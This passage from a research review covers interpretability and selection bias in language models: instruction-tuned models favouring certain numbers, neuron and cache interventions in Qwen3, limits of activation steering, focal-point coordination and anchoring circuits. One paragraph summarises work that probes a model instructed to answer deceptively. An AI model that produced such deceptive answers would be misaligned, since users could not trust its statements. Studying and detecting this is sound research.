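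It is less certain that tuning caused the concentration, because the base and tuned models saw different prompts. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, kept the prompt fixed and changed only the weights. They took the difference between a base model's weights and those of its tuned version, and added varying amounts of it to the base model. They then measured the average distance from the requested probabilities over five tasks, including a fair coin and a uniform choice from 1 to 5. For the first tuning stage of OLMo-2, the distance was 0.236 with none of the difference added, 0.317 with all of it and 0.410 with 1.25 times as much.

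A version of Qwen2.5 with extensive further training on code stayed about as close to the targets as its base model (0.168 against 0.203), while the instruction-tuned version was at 0.540. This suggests that further training alone doesn't explain the concentration. Together with Ansari's results, it makes a strong case that instruction tuning causes most of it, at least in small open models.

### Where the measurement departs from ordinary use

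Prefilling the start of the model's reply, which users don't do, can change the answer. The tuned Qwen3-1.7B chose 15 with a probability of 99% when its reply began with "Answer: ", but without the prefill its most likely choice was 12, at 81%. The prefill made no difference for gemma-3-4b, which chose 17 with a probability above 99% either way. Without the prefill, Qwen3-0.6B was most likely to begin its reply with "Sure", and its valid mass was only 0.21.

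Ansari also turned off the Qwen3 models' default reasoning, so the results may not apply to these models as people normally use them. Coronado-Blázquez let the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reason before answering, which sometimes took minutes. More than 60% of its replies proposed a Python function that it could not run, and about 10% included the idea of using the digits of π. The final answer often differed from the number chosen in its reasoning. Its answers varied somewhat more than those of most other models in the study, but were still far from uniformly distributed.

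Another limitation is that Ansari used one main prompt, in English. Huang and Liu tested Qwen3-8B on the range 1 to 30 with other wordings, measuring its choice after the model's own opening words. It split almost evenly between 15 (53%) and 17 (47%), whereas in Ansari's test it chose 17 at least 95% of the time. The scoring also differed. Huang and Liu count a number once any non-digit follows it, so "17 is my choice" would count. We can't tell which of these differences matters most. The prompt's language can also have a large effect. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi-K2.5 was nearly uniform when asked in English for a random integer from −10 to 10, but gave a single answer when asked in Chinese.

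The word "random" also changes what the measurement means. A model that always answers 17 to "Give me a random integer" has failed to do what the user wanted, so its distance from a uniform distribution measures error. Always answering 17 to "Give me a number" isn't wrong, so there the same distance measures only a preference.

### What sampling studies add

Ansari's models have at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind popular chatbots. Studies that count answers can include larger models, because they need only the text of the replies. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, collected 1,500 integers from 0 to 10 from each of ten models: Llama-3.1 and four tuned versions of it, each at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The base models chose 7 most often, and the tuned models favoured it much more strongly. The larger models'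 answers were further from a uniform distribution than those of the smaller models.

Coronado-Blázquez made 75,600 requests to six models, in seven languages and at six temperatures. The favourite was usually 3 when the range was 1 to 5 and 7 when it was 1 to 10, as in Ansari's study. Higher temperatures often did not spread the answers out. Even at a temperature of 2, Gemini 2.0 always chose 7 from 1 to 10 when asked in English, though only 34% of the time in Japanese. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose 42 from 1 to 100 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls, so excluding the favourite mostly moved the concentration to another number.

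The result also depends on whether the model gives one number per reply or many. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for numbers from 15 probability distributions. When each of 1,000 numbers came from a separate request, ten of the models failed the statistical test for every distribution. When a model wrote all 1,000 numbers in one reply, the best model passed 40% of the tests and the median model 7%.

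West and Potts found one reason for such a difference. In sequences of ten numbers from 0 to 10, random draws most often contain three repeats, but the tuned models most often produced none. Avoiding repeats spreads the numbers out without making them random. Each answer in a list therefore depends partly on the model's earlier answers, so separate requests are better for studying how the model selects a value.

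### Tools and programming languages

When a user asks for the weather in Paris, an AI agent may have several online services that can supply it. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses ten groups of five services, with 100 requests per group that any of the five could handle. Each request was run five times, with the list rotated so that each service came first once. The total variation distance between the model's choices and a uniform distribution was calculated separately for services and for list positions. A model that always chose the first service on the list would score 0 for services and 0.8, the maximum, for positions.

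Averaged over the ten groups, the seven models that Blankenstein and colleagues compared scored between 0.25 and 0.37 for services and between 0.17 and 0.50 for positions. These choices have causes that the number request excludes. Models tended to choose services whose descriptions resembled the user's request, and scrambling the descriptions changed the choices more than scrambling the names. Still, the seven features the researchers measured explained less than 40% of the variation in how often models chose each service. Familiarity played some part, since Qwen3-8B chose one service 0.6% of the time before further training on text about it and 12.8% of the time afterwards.

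Programming languages are a less clean comparison, because they are seldom equally good for a job. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models coding tasks without naming a language, and Python appeared in the solutions to 90–97% of them. In five further projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a low-latency trading platform, it was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. When asked to rank the best languages for each project, the models put their most used language first in only 7 of the 40.

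Jang and colleagues found a similar gap between what a model can describe and what it does. GPT-4o could state the requested probabilities almost perfectly in a single reply, but its separate answers were nearly always the same. The two gaps may have different causes, though, because Python is a worse choice than the alternatives for a trading platform, while 17 is only a predictable number.

### Is there a link to number choice?

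Ansari suggests that the habits found with numbers could affect tie-breaking and choices between equivalent options, but does not test this. Huang and Liu also ran experiments only with numbers.

Some studies test the same models on abstract and practical tasks. Zhao and colleagues asked models to write medical multiple-choice questions with the right answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. GPT-4o put 47% of the right answers at B and 6% at D. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer opinion surveys in the role of different people, repeating each question 50 times per person. For 57% of the person-question pairs, it gave the same answer every time. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) took its hypothesis from Coronado-Blázquez's number study and found that models whose answers described a choice between two people, such as a man and a woman, as random often kept choosing the same person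 after the order of the two changed.

These results show that the lack of variety extends beyond numbers. But in each case the answers were supposed to vary, whether by instruction, by the survey's design or by the model's own account. By contrast, a user who asks an agent for the weather doesn't need it to vary which weather service it uses.

A direct test would have the same base and tuned models choose both numbers and tools, to see whether tuning concentrates both choices and whether the models most fixed on one number are also the most fixed on one tool. Researchers could then check whether editing a neuron that changes the chosen number also changes the chosen tool. No published study appears to have done this, and Blankenstein and colleagues left the effect of preference tuning on tool choice to future work. Larger models were less biased in choosing tools, but West and Potts found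 that larger models were further from uniform in choosing numbers. This hints that the two choices depend on different processes, but the evidence is weak because the studies used different models and prompts.

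## Tracing a selected value to parts of the model

A distribution over thirty numbers shows which number a model favours, but not which internal parts produce that preference. Huang and Liu looked for those parts in Qwen3-4B, the related Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and the larger Qwen3-8B. In each model they found one neuron that can change the chosen number, and in Qwen3-4B they followed its effect through later layers. But their tests showed that the neuron contributes very little when nobody interferes with it.

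### Finding a neuron that changes the choice

Testing every neuron in Qwen3-4B separately would take hundreds of thousands of runs. Huang and Liu narrowed the field with an estimate. They ran twelve wordings of the number request with the range 1 to 30, and again with upper limits of 20, 35, 40 and 50. For each neuron, they multiplied the change in its activation $z$ between two ranges by the rate at which a small change in $z$ shifts the preference for 17 over the other range's answer:

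$$\text{score} = (z_{\text{other}} - z_{30}) \times \frac{\partial}{\partial z}\ln\frac{P(17)}{P(\text{other answer})}$$

If the activation rises by 4 and each unit of that rise adds 0.2 to the logarithm, the score is 0.8. A neuron with a large score, positive or negative, responds to the range and has some influence on the answer. The estimate assumes that the effect is linear, so it can only identify candidates. A second score used each neuron's direct effect on the first digit.

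Huang and Liu took twenty candidate neurons from the last quarter of the layers and set each to zero in turn. They rejected any neuron whose removal changed the model's usual answer for 1 to 10, 1 to 30 or 1 to 100. They then chose the remaining neuron whose removal most increased the probability of 17 for 1 to 40. In Qwen3-4B this was neuron 8172 in layer 29, counting layers from 0. It ranked first on the gradient score and 31st on the other score. Huang and Liu had already found it in exploratory tests, so the formal search served mainly to compare it with alternatives. In two larger models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, no single neuron met the criterion.

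The next test used twenty new wordings of the 1-to-40 request. Huang and Liu sampled 32 replies to each wording that produced an answer in a suitable format.

| Model | Wordings used | Replies of 17, untouched | Replies of 17, neuron at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 17 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

This is a very large effect for one neuron. It doesn't depend on the wordings that Huang and Liu used to find it, but it does depend on the range. In the 2507 variant, zeroing the neuron raised the probability of 17 by 0.28 for the range 1 to 35, by 0.03 for 1 to 38, and not at all for 1 to 45. In Qwen3-4B, zeroing it changed an answer that should have stayed the same, from 13 to 5 for 1 to 20. None of the three models met every criterion that Huang and Liu had set beforehand. Zeroing a hundred random neurons barely changed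 the probability of 17, but this is a weak control because some of those neurons may have been nearly inactive to begin with, although their output weights were of similar size.

On two wordings of the 1-to-40 request, Qwen3-4B normally answers 23, but it answers 17 when neuron 8172 is zeroed. Huang and Liu's fits suggest that the neuron normally makes numbers beginning with 2 or 3 more likely relative to numbers beginning with 1. Without that effect, the rest of the model produces 17, so it would be a mistake to call neuron 8172 a "17 neuron". Most of the change also comes from other parts of the model. For one of these wordings, the neuron's own contribution makes up about 7% of the shift from 2 to 1 as the first digit, while the altered outputs of the MLPs in layers 32 to 35 make up 87%.

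### An edit that changes 17 to 15

Huang and Liu used a smaller edit to study the choice of the second digit. Qwen3-4B answers 17 to "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]." Just before the answer, the neuron's activation is −9.86. When they raised it by 1.82, to −8.04, the model answered 15. The probability of 17 fell from 60% to 49%, and that of 15 rose from 40% to 51%. The increase was a quarter of the typical change in this activation when the upper limit goes from 30 to 35.

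Both runs first output 1, and the edit ends before the model processes that digit. The visible text is therefore identical when the model outputs 7 or 5, so the difference must come from something stored earlier. Each attention layer caches keys and values for every position. Later positions use the keys to determine how much to draw from an earlier position, and they copy its values in that proportion. The edit in layer 29 changes the cached keys and values of one position in layers 30 to 35.

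Huang and Liu exchanged parts of this cache between the two runs. For attention heads that read the cache, they also substituted outputs recorded after restoring the original values in layers 32 and 33. They measured the logit difference between 7 and 5 as the second digit.

| Run | 7 minus 5 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | +0.390 | 17 |
| Edited | −0.030 | 15 |
| Unedited, with the edited cache in layers 32–33 | +0.104 | 17 |
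| Edited, with the original cache in layers 32–33 | +0.257 | 17 |
| Edited, with head 26 of layer 33 replaced | +0.123 | 17 |
| Edited, with the other 31 heads of layer 33 replaced | +0.004 | 17 |
| Edited, head 26 replaced, later MLPs held fixed | +0.003 | 17 |
| Edited, other 31 heads replaced, later MLPs held fixed | +0.001 | 17 |

Swapping the cache in layers 32 and 33 between the edited and unedited runs produces about 68% of the edit's effect in either direction. The answer changes only when the unedited cache is put into the edited run, because the edited run starts 0.03 from a tie and the unedited run starts 0.39 from one. Counting changed answers would therefore wrongly suggest that this part of the cache matters for restoring 17 but not for producing 15. Swapping the values alone produces about 54% of the edit's effect, compared with 14% for the keys.

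Replacing head 26 moved the logit difference by 0.153, while replacing the other 31 heads together moved it by 0.034. Yet the two replacements made almost the same direct contribution to the logits, 0.022 and 0.023. Huang and Liu then repeated both replacements while holding the MLP outputs of layers 34 and 35 at their values from the edited run, so that these MLPs couldn't change in response. The gap between the two effects fell from 0.119 to 0.0025. Head 26 therefore matters more mainly because of how the later MLPs respond to it, an effect that a sum of direct contributions leaves out.

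This explains part of the path from the edit to the answer. Head 26 accounts for 36% of the edit's effect, and replacing the other heads also restores 17. Huang and Liu do not claim to have found a complete circuit.

### Why the answer rarely changes

Huang and Liu found the 17-to-15 case by searching for an intervention that changed the model's top answer. Of the 199 combinations of prompt and intervention they measured, across eighteen prompts, only one did. On that prompt, 17 and 15 were nearly tied. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities was 0.390 nats (units of natural logarithm), so 17 was about 1.5 times as likely as 15. The median gap across the eighteen prompts was 19.775 nats, which makes one number almost 400 million times as likely as the other. An edit that shifts the gap by 0.42 nats can change the top answer when the gap is 0.390 nats, but not when it is near the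 median.

The same edit lowered 17 relative to 15 more consistently than it changed the model's answer. It did so on all eighteen prompts, by an average of 0.284 nats. On a new prompt, a 5% stronger edit lowered the logit difference between 7 and 5 from 10.93 to 10.57, but the model still answered 17.

Huang and Liu then wrote twelve new wordings and set the rules for using them in advance. A wording qualified only if the model chose 17 without intervention, and only one did. The model chose 15 on five of the others, chose 23, 25 and 5 on one each, and reached the length limit before choosing on the remaining three. On the qualifying wording, the edit lowered the logit difference from 5.85 to 5.44, and the model still chose 17. As before, holding the late MLPs fixed nearly closed the gap between head 26 and the other heads, reducing it from 0.147 to 0.010.

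The finding about the late MLPs has thus recurred once on new wording, but the changed answer has not recurred. Huang and Liu made no edits on the other eleven wordings, so one in twelve isn't a success rate for the mechanism. But the screening shows that a preference for 17 that looks firm on "Give me a number between 1 and 30" can disappear when the request is phrased differently.

### Swapping in values from other prompts

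In the interventions so far, the researcher chose the neuron's value. Huang and Liu used natural swaps to test whether the neuron's own changes explain why the model responds differently to different prompts. They ran the model on an ordinary request for a number and on a request that every number be equally likely, which lead to very different distributions. They then took the neuron's activation from one run, the donor, and put it into the other, the recipient. If the neuron carries the effect of the instruction, the recipient's distribution should move most of the way to the donor's.

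Their progress score is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \text{JS}(p_j^{\text{patched}},\, p_j^{\text{donor}})}{\sum_j \text{JS}(p_j^{\text{recipient}},\, p_j^{\text{donor}})}$$

where $j$ runs over the pairs of prompts. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions $p$ and $q$ differ by comparing each with their average $m$:

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_n p(n)\ln\frac{p(n)}{m(n)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_n q(n)\ln\frac{q(n)}{m(n)}$$

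A score of 0 means no progress, 1 means that the swap reproduces the donor's distribution, and a negative score means that the swap moves the output away from it. The score compares distributions, so it can differ from the share of the distance covered in logits. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the log-odds of one are −16 in the recipient and +8 in the donor. A swap that raises them to −4 covers half that distance, but the answer's probability is still only 2%, against almost 100% in the donor, and $F$ is 0.065.

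In a separate comparison of ordinary requests and requests for a random number, Huang and Liu also tried replacing the whole residual stream at layer 29.

| Prompts compared | What was swapped | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and equal-probability | One neuron | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Ordinary and random | One neuron | −0.06 | – | −0.04 |
| Ordinary and random | Whole residual stream | 0.42 | – | 0.35 |

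The single neuron carried almost none of the difference between instructions, and in the second comparison it moved the output slightly the wrong way. Much of the difference passes through layer 29 at that position, but in other parts of the stream, which the larger scores cannot be used to identify. Replacing the whole stream after the last layer would give a perfect match for the next token in any model, because the logits are computed only from that stream.

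Individual swaps varied around the averages. Between 7% and 13% of the swaps between ordinary and equal-probability requests moved the distribution by a total variation distance of more than 0.1, some towards the donor and some away from it. The neuron also tended to change little between the two instructions. Sixteen control neurons had similarly small effects.

Huang and Liu found a different reason for failure when they varied a number given earlier in the conversation. Varying it changed the neuron's activation by 4.9 units in Qwen3-4B, more than twice the size of the 17-to-15 edit. But the neuron had little effect on the second answer, so the swap scored 0.0007. Replacing the cached keys and values of the earlier number scored 0.75 and 0.90 on a narrower measure that fixed the first digit.

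These swaps are a somewhat unfair test of the neuron, because Huang and Liu chose it for its response to the range, not to instructions or earlier numbers. They did put some activations from 1-to-35 prompts into 1-to-30 prompts, for this neuron and one other. None of the nineteen swaps they measured changed the top answer, but they skipped seventeen others as too large, and the two ranges could have had the same top answer to begin with. A larger set of swaps between ranges with different top answers would be the fairest test of what this neuron normally does.

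### Controlling a behaviour and explaining it

The same gap appears in work on factual questions, where a model must recognise whether it knows the answer. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined a published result about Gemma 2 2B. The result relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the residual stream as a sum of many features, called latents, only a few of which are active at once. One latent tends to be more active when a question names a film, city, song or basketball player that the model doesn't know. Adding this latent's direction to the residual stream makes the model decline to answer, which suggests that the model uses the latent to judge whether it knows the answer.

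Che and Li reproduced the steering, which raised the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%. But the steering pushed the latent to about 118, and it never exceeded 32 on unedited prompts. When they set it to about 15.5, near the top of its usual range, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Part of the difference arises because the published method edits several tokens, while Che and Li edited only one in this test. The fairer comparison is with setting the latent to 118 at that one token, which raised the share of declined questions by 12 points.

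They then ran three tests with values from real prompts. Installation copies the feature's value from a question about an unknown name into a matched question about a known one, to see whether the model starts to decline to answer. Removal copies the value the other way. Rescue disturbs an earlier part of the model, restores only the feature, and measures how much of the behaviour returns. They scored installation and removal as shares of the natural difference between the two kinds of question, and rescue as a share of the disturbance's effect.

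| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-name latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 grammar features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The model declined 27.7 points more often for unknown names than for known ones, and the unknown-name latent accounts for about three of those points. None of the four results for the latents is distinguishable from zero.

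The last row shows that the tests can succeed. Its features concern whether a subject is singular or plural, which determines whether "is" or "are" should follow a phrase such as "The nurse". Swapping all 147 features reproduced almost all of the natural difference. This is a simple task in a tiny model, but it suggests that single latents and neurons may score badly because the natural signal is spread over many parts. Another of Che and Li's experiments also supports this explanation. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher on questions that used common names, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than on those that used rare aliases, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole residual stream from the common-name prompt recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying the known-name latent recovered none.

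The two known–unknown directions show why one test isn't enough. Each is the difference between a model's average activations for known and for unknown names. In Llama, installing the direction's value is nearly sufficient to make the model decline, but removing it hardly stops the model from declining. Other parts may carry the same information and compensate. In Gemma, removal has a large effect and installation a small one, as one would expect if the direction works only together with other parts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) draws the same distinction for patching in general: replacing activations one way tests whether a part is sufficient, and replacing them the other way tests whether it is necessary. A study that reports only a successful patch has found what *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls a "control handle", which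 is sufficient but not shown to be necessary.

The installation score also depends on how a value is written into the model. A second method matched the requested values of the grammar features more exactly but scored 0.80, compared with 0.95 for the first. Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the autoencoder's output, and the two methods change the stream differently.

An edit can control a model's output without explaining how the model normally produces it, often because the edit is too large. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave models worked examples of a task, such as English–Spanish word pairs, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated it. Adding a steering vector taken from prompts with correct examples restored much of the right behaviour, but the vector was 77 times as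 large as the natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as large in a Llama model. At its natural size, it had almost no effect. Replacing only the steered layer's activation with the one from the correct prompt had less than 2% of the effect of continuing the replacement through all later layers.

Shih and colleagues also built a case in which the model does compute with the edited value. They trained models to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. When they changed the internal representation of a written state but left the text alone, the model applied the next move to the changed state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. Random edits had this effect about 2% of the time. When the next move was different, the result changed accordingly, so the edit hadn't simply pushed the model towards one output. A number request can't be checked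 this way, because no rule determines what should follow from an altered preference.

The size of the edit is a poor explanation for Huang and Liu's case, since their edit from 17 to 15 was smaller than the neuron's natural variation. Even modest edits can combine internal values in ways that real prompts never do. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random vector almost surely produces a state that no prompt produces. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can change the output by activating a normally dormant pathway, which makes it look as if the researcher had changed the intended feature.

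### Readable signals and risky choices

A researcher may also start from a signal that is easy to read inside the model and assume that the model acts on it. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested this assumption using the realization effect, which is people's tendency to take more risk after a paper loss and less after a realized loss. An investor whose shares have fallen in value has a paper loss, which becomes a realized loss if they sell.

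Walsh and Barkett used 756 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair describing a paper outcome and the other a realized outcome. They averaged Gemma 3 4B's layer 18 activations for each type of prompt and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. On new pairs, the realized prompt scored higher along this direction 91% of the time. They then steered the model along it on 648 prompts that asked for a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level of 1 to 5. The median change in both answers was zero at every steering strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when they steered towards "realized" and by 12 francs when they steered towards "paper".

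They suggest that the direction tracks the meaning of the prompt without feeding into the part of the model that produces the numbers. Steering that was too weak to matter would also fail to produce opposite changes when reversed, so their argument that weak steering can't explain the result isn't convincing. When they asked the model to label each situation, pushing towards "realized" raised the share of that label only from 14% to 20%, so the edit barely affected even the model's reading of the prompt. About a quarter of the wager prompts gave no usable comparison. They tested one layer of one model and never removed the signal, so the model might still use it in combination with other signals.

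Other studies give firmer evidence that a signal can be readable from a model's activations and yet may have little effect on its behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively and then removed small sets of autoencoder features. Removing features that were important to both the probe and the model's output reversed up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe reversed 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction that perfectly separates invented names from real ones, but steering along it made the model fabricate more.

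Whether steering works can depend on how the direction is chosen. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had Gemma 2 9B make 3,000 choices between gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100, then fitted a direction to the preferences revealed. Steering along this direction made the model more or less willing to gamble, while steering along one built from words associated with risk and safety had little effect. A direction fitted to behaviour may therefore succeed where one fitted to the wording of prompts fails, which makes Walsh and Barkett's null result weaker evidence about risk choices in general. The steering result is still only evidence about control, and only swaps at natural values could show whether Gemma's unedited gambles depend on the fitted direction.

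## Isolating salience: default choices, irrelevant numbers and conspicuous cues

Tracing salience to parts of a model requires a prompt in which something stands out for no good reason and little else affects the answer. Salience covers at least three effects, and each needs its own prompt. A model may favour one of several equally good options by default. An irrelevant number may shift the answer towards it. A conspicuous detail may lead the model to overlook an unstated requirement.

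| Effect | Minimal prompt | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Default choice | Choose one: Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening. | The same list, with points only for matching a partner |
| Irrelevant number | The slot machine stopped on 114. How much does a pelican weigh? | The same prompt with XXX in place of 114 |
| Conspicuous cue | My car is dirty. The car wash is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive? | An errand at the car wash that doesn't need the car |

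### Default choices and focal points

Suppose two people who can't communicate each name a number from 1 to 100, and win a prize only if the numbers match. Random choices would match 1% of the time. People often do better, because many choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such options, which are now called focal points. They stand out for reasons other than their payoff, and they help people coordinate because each player can expect the other to notice them too.

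*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on games of this kind. One game offers the five times of the week in the table above, each worth 10 points, and comes with three different instructions.

| Instruction | Points if the choices match | Points if they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Pick an option | 10 | 10 |
| Guess your partner's choice | 10 for the guesser | 0 |
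| Coordinate with your partner | 10 each | 0 |

Under the third instruction, every matching pair of answers is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player could gain by changing their answer alone. All five equilibria have the same payoffs, so the payoffs give no reason to prefer Saturday night to Monday morning. Two players who both choose Saturday night earn 10 points each, compared with an average of 2 if they choose at random.

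Free picking reveals the default. A player who relies on habit will give the same answer when asked to coordinate, whereas a player who thinks about the partner may switch to something the partner is likely to choose. Aharon and colleagues measured agreement with a normalised coordination index:

$$\text{NCI} = k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{n_j(n_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of options, $n$ the number of answers, and $n_j$ the number of answers for option $j$. The sum is the probability that two answers drawn at random agree. With five options, random choice gives an index of about 1, and perfect agreement gives 5. If 90 answers split evenly between two of the five options, the index is 2.47.

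The human scores come from an experiment that Bardsley and colleagues published in 2010, with 14 questions in Amsterdam and 14 in Nottingham. The models answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. These are averages over the questions:

| Players | Pick | Guess | Coordinate | Rise from pick to coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 | 0.73 |
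| Llama 70B models | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 72B models | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 0.15 |
| People, Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 | 0.98 |
| Llama 70B models | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 72B models | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 | 0.15 |

People's choices rarely match when they pick freely, but match much more often when they have a reason to agree. The models' answers match almost as often without a partner as with one. Most of the models' apparent skill at coordination therefore comes from shared defaults, much like the numbers that tuned models pick most often.

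The index can miss a change in which option is favoured, though, because it measures only how concentrated the answers are. One Nottingham question offers champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. When asked to coordinate, people overwhelmingly chose money. The models mostly chose chocolate or money when picking and chocolate when coordinating. The instruction changed their answers, but their index barely moved (2.8 and 2.71). A better test of habit would compare the picking and coordinating distributions option by option.

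The index may also be unfair to models that reason about a partner. Choosing among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people who were coordinating favoured Florida, while the models nearly always chose the first option. They often explained that another model would probably do the same. That strategy is sensible if both players see the options in the same order, and the prompt doesn't mention that the order varies. But the index pools answers across orders, so the strategy looks like a failure to coordinate.

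More reasoning didn't help either. GPT-oss-120B wrote longer justifications but often still chose the first option. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number, a property few people would notice. Telling the models that they were in Nottingham raised the index for the times of the week to 4.74, and nearly every answer was Saturday night. However, it also raised the index for free picking to 4.67. The extra context had given the models a stronger default, so they would have agreed even without considering a partner.

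### Irrelevant numbers

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries, after a wheel of fortune had stopped on a number. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped on 10, and 45% when it stopped on 65. This pull of an earlier number on a later judgement is called anchoring, and the earlier number is the anchor.

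Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that carry the anchoring effect. Before each of 100 factual questions with numerical answers, they put a sentence about a slot machine that contained either a low or a high anchor. In one question, the right answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49. The model replied with the letter of one of nine options, which always included the right answer and both anchors. The control prompt replaced the anchor with a string of X's of the same token length, to separate the effect of the number from that of the sentence around it.

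Their main measure compares the option for the right answer with the option for the anchor:

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{correct}) - \text{logit}(\text{anchor}), \qquad \Delta m = m_{\text{anchored}} - m_{\text{control}}$$

A negative $\Delta m$ means that the model's preference has shifted towards the anchor relative to the right answer. The paper also measured how far the model's average answer moved, as a share of the range covered by the options.

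| Model | Shift in average answer, low anchor | Shift, high anchor | Δm, low anchor | Δm, high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.112 | +0.134 | −1.28 | −2.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.141 | +0.202 | −3.69 | −7.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.035 | +0.042 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.063 | +0.023 | −0.78 | −1.41 |

All four models' answers moved towards the anchor, but the two measures can diverge. A fall of 7.10 in the logit difference cuts the odds of the right answer against the anchor by a factor of about 1,200, yet the average answer moved by only a fifth of the range. Across questions, the correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.18 to 0.75.

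A researcher who had simplified this task by cutting the list to two options might have concluded that the tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, doesn't anchor. With two options, 2% of the questions produced the expected shift in both directions, and on average both anchors pushed the model's answers the wrong way. With nine options, 66% of the questions produced the expected shift in both directions. For the base Qwen model, the figure rose from 27% with two options to 93% with nine.

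### The pathways that carry an anchor

Owusu and colleagues then searched for circuits. They scored components, such as attention heads, and edges, the connections from one component's output to another's input. Like Huang and Liu in their search for neurons, they estimated each effect from a gradient instead of testing it directly. The best version of this estimate averages the gradient over several steps between the control input and the anchored one.

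To test a circuit, they ran the control prompt, kept the circuit's activations, and replaced everything else with activations from the anchored run. Faithfulness is the share of the difference in $m$ that survives:

$$f = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{anchored}}}{m_{\text{control}} - m_{\text{anchored}}}$$

If $m$ is 4.0 on the control prompt, 1.0 on the anchored prompt and 3.7 with only the circuit preserved, faithfulness is 0.9. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, the best edge method scored between 0.92 and 0.97, and the corresponding method for whole components scored between 0.60 and 0.71. Anchoring therefore seems to depend more on particular connections than on a few biased heads. But edges are also a finer unit, so a circuit made of them can leave out more that doesn't matter.

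Low and high anchors acted through much the same pathways. When the researchers kept the top 5% of edges for each, the two circuits shared 66% to 71% of them. Circuits found with one kind of anchor also worked for the other, with average faithfulness between 0.93 and 0.98. These scores were within about 0.04 of those for circuits found with the kind of anchor being tested. Random sets of edges did much worse.

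Transfer between base and tuned models was less reliable, although their circuits shared nearly as many edges (64% to 66%). For low anchors, faithfulness in the base Qwen model fell from 0.917 with its own 5% circuit to 0.291 with the tuned model's circuit. In the tuned Llama model, it fell from 0.408 to 0.166 with the base model's circuit. Transfer was often better for high anchors. Counting shared edges would not have revealed the less reliable transfer, because a circuit can fail when it lacks a few important edges.

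These pathways may copy the anchor rather than distort the model's estimate. The anchor is always among the options, so a model could favour it just because the same number appeared earlier in the prompt. That would raise the anchor's probability relative to the right answer's and also shift the average answer. To tell copying from a change in the estimate, a researcher could leave the anchor out of the options and check whether nearby numbers still gain probability. Asking for an estimate without listing options would also help, and Owusu and colleagues name this as a next step.

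### What domain content adds to anchoring

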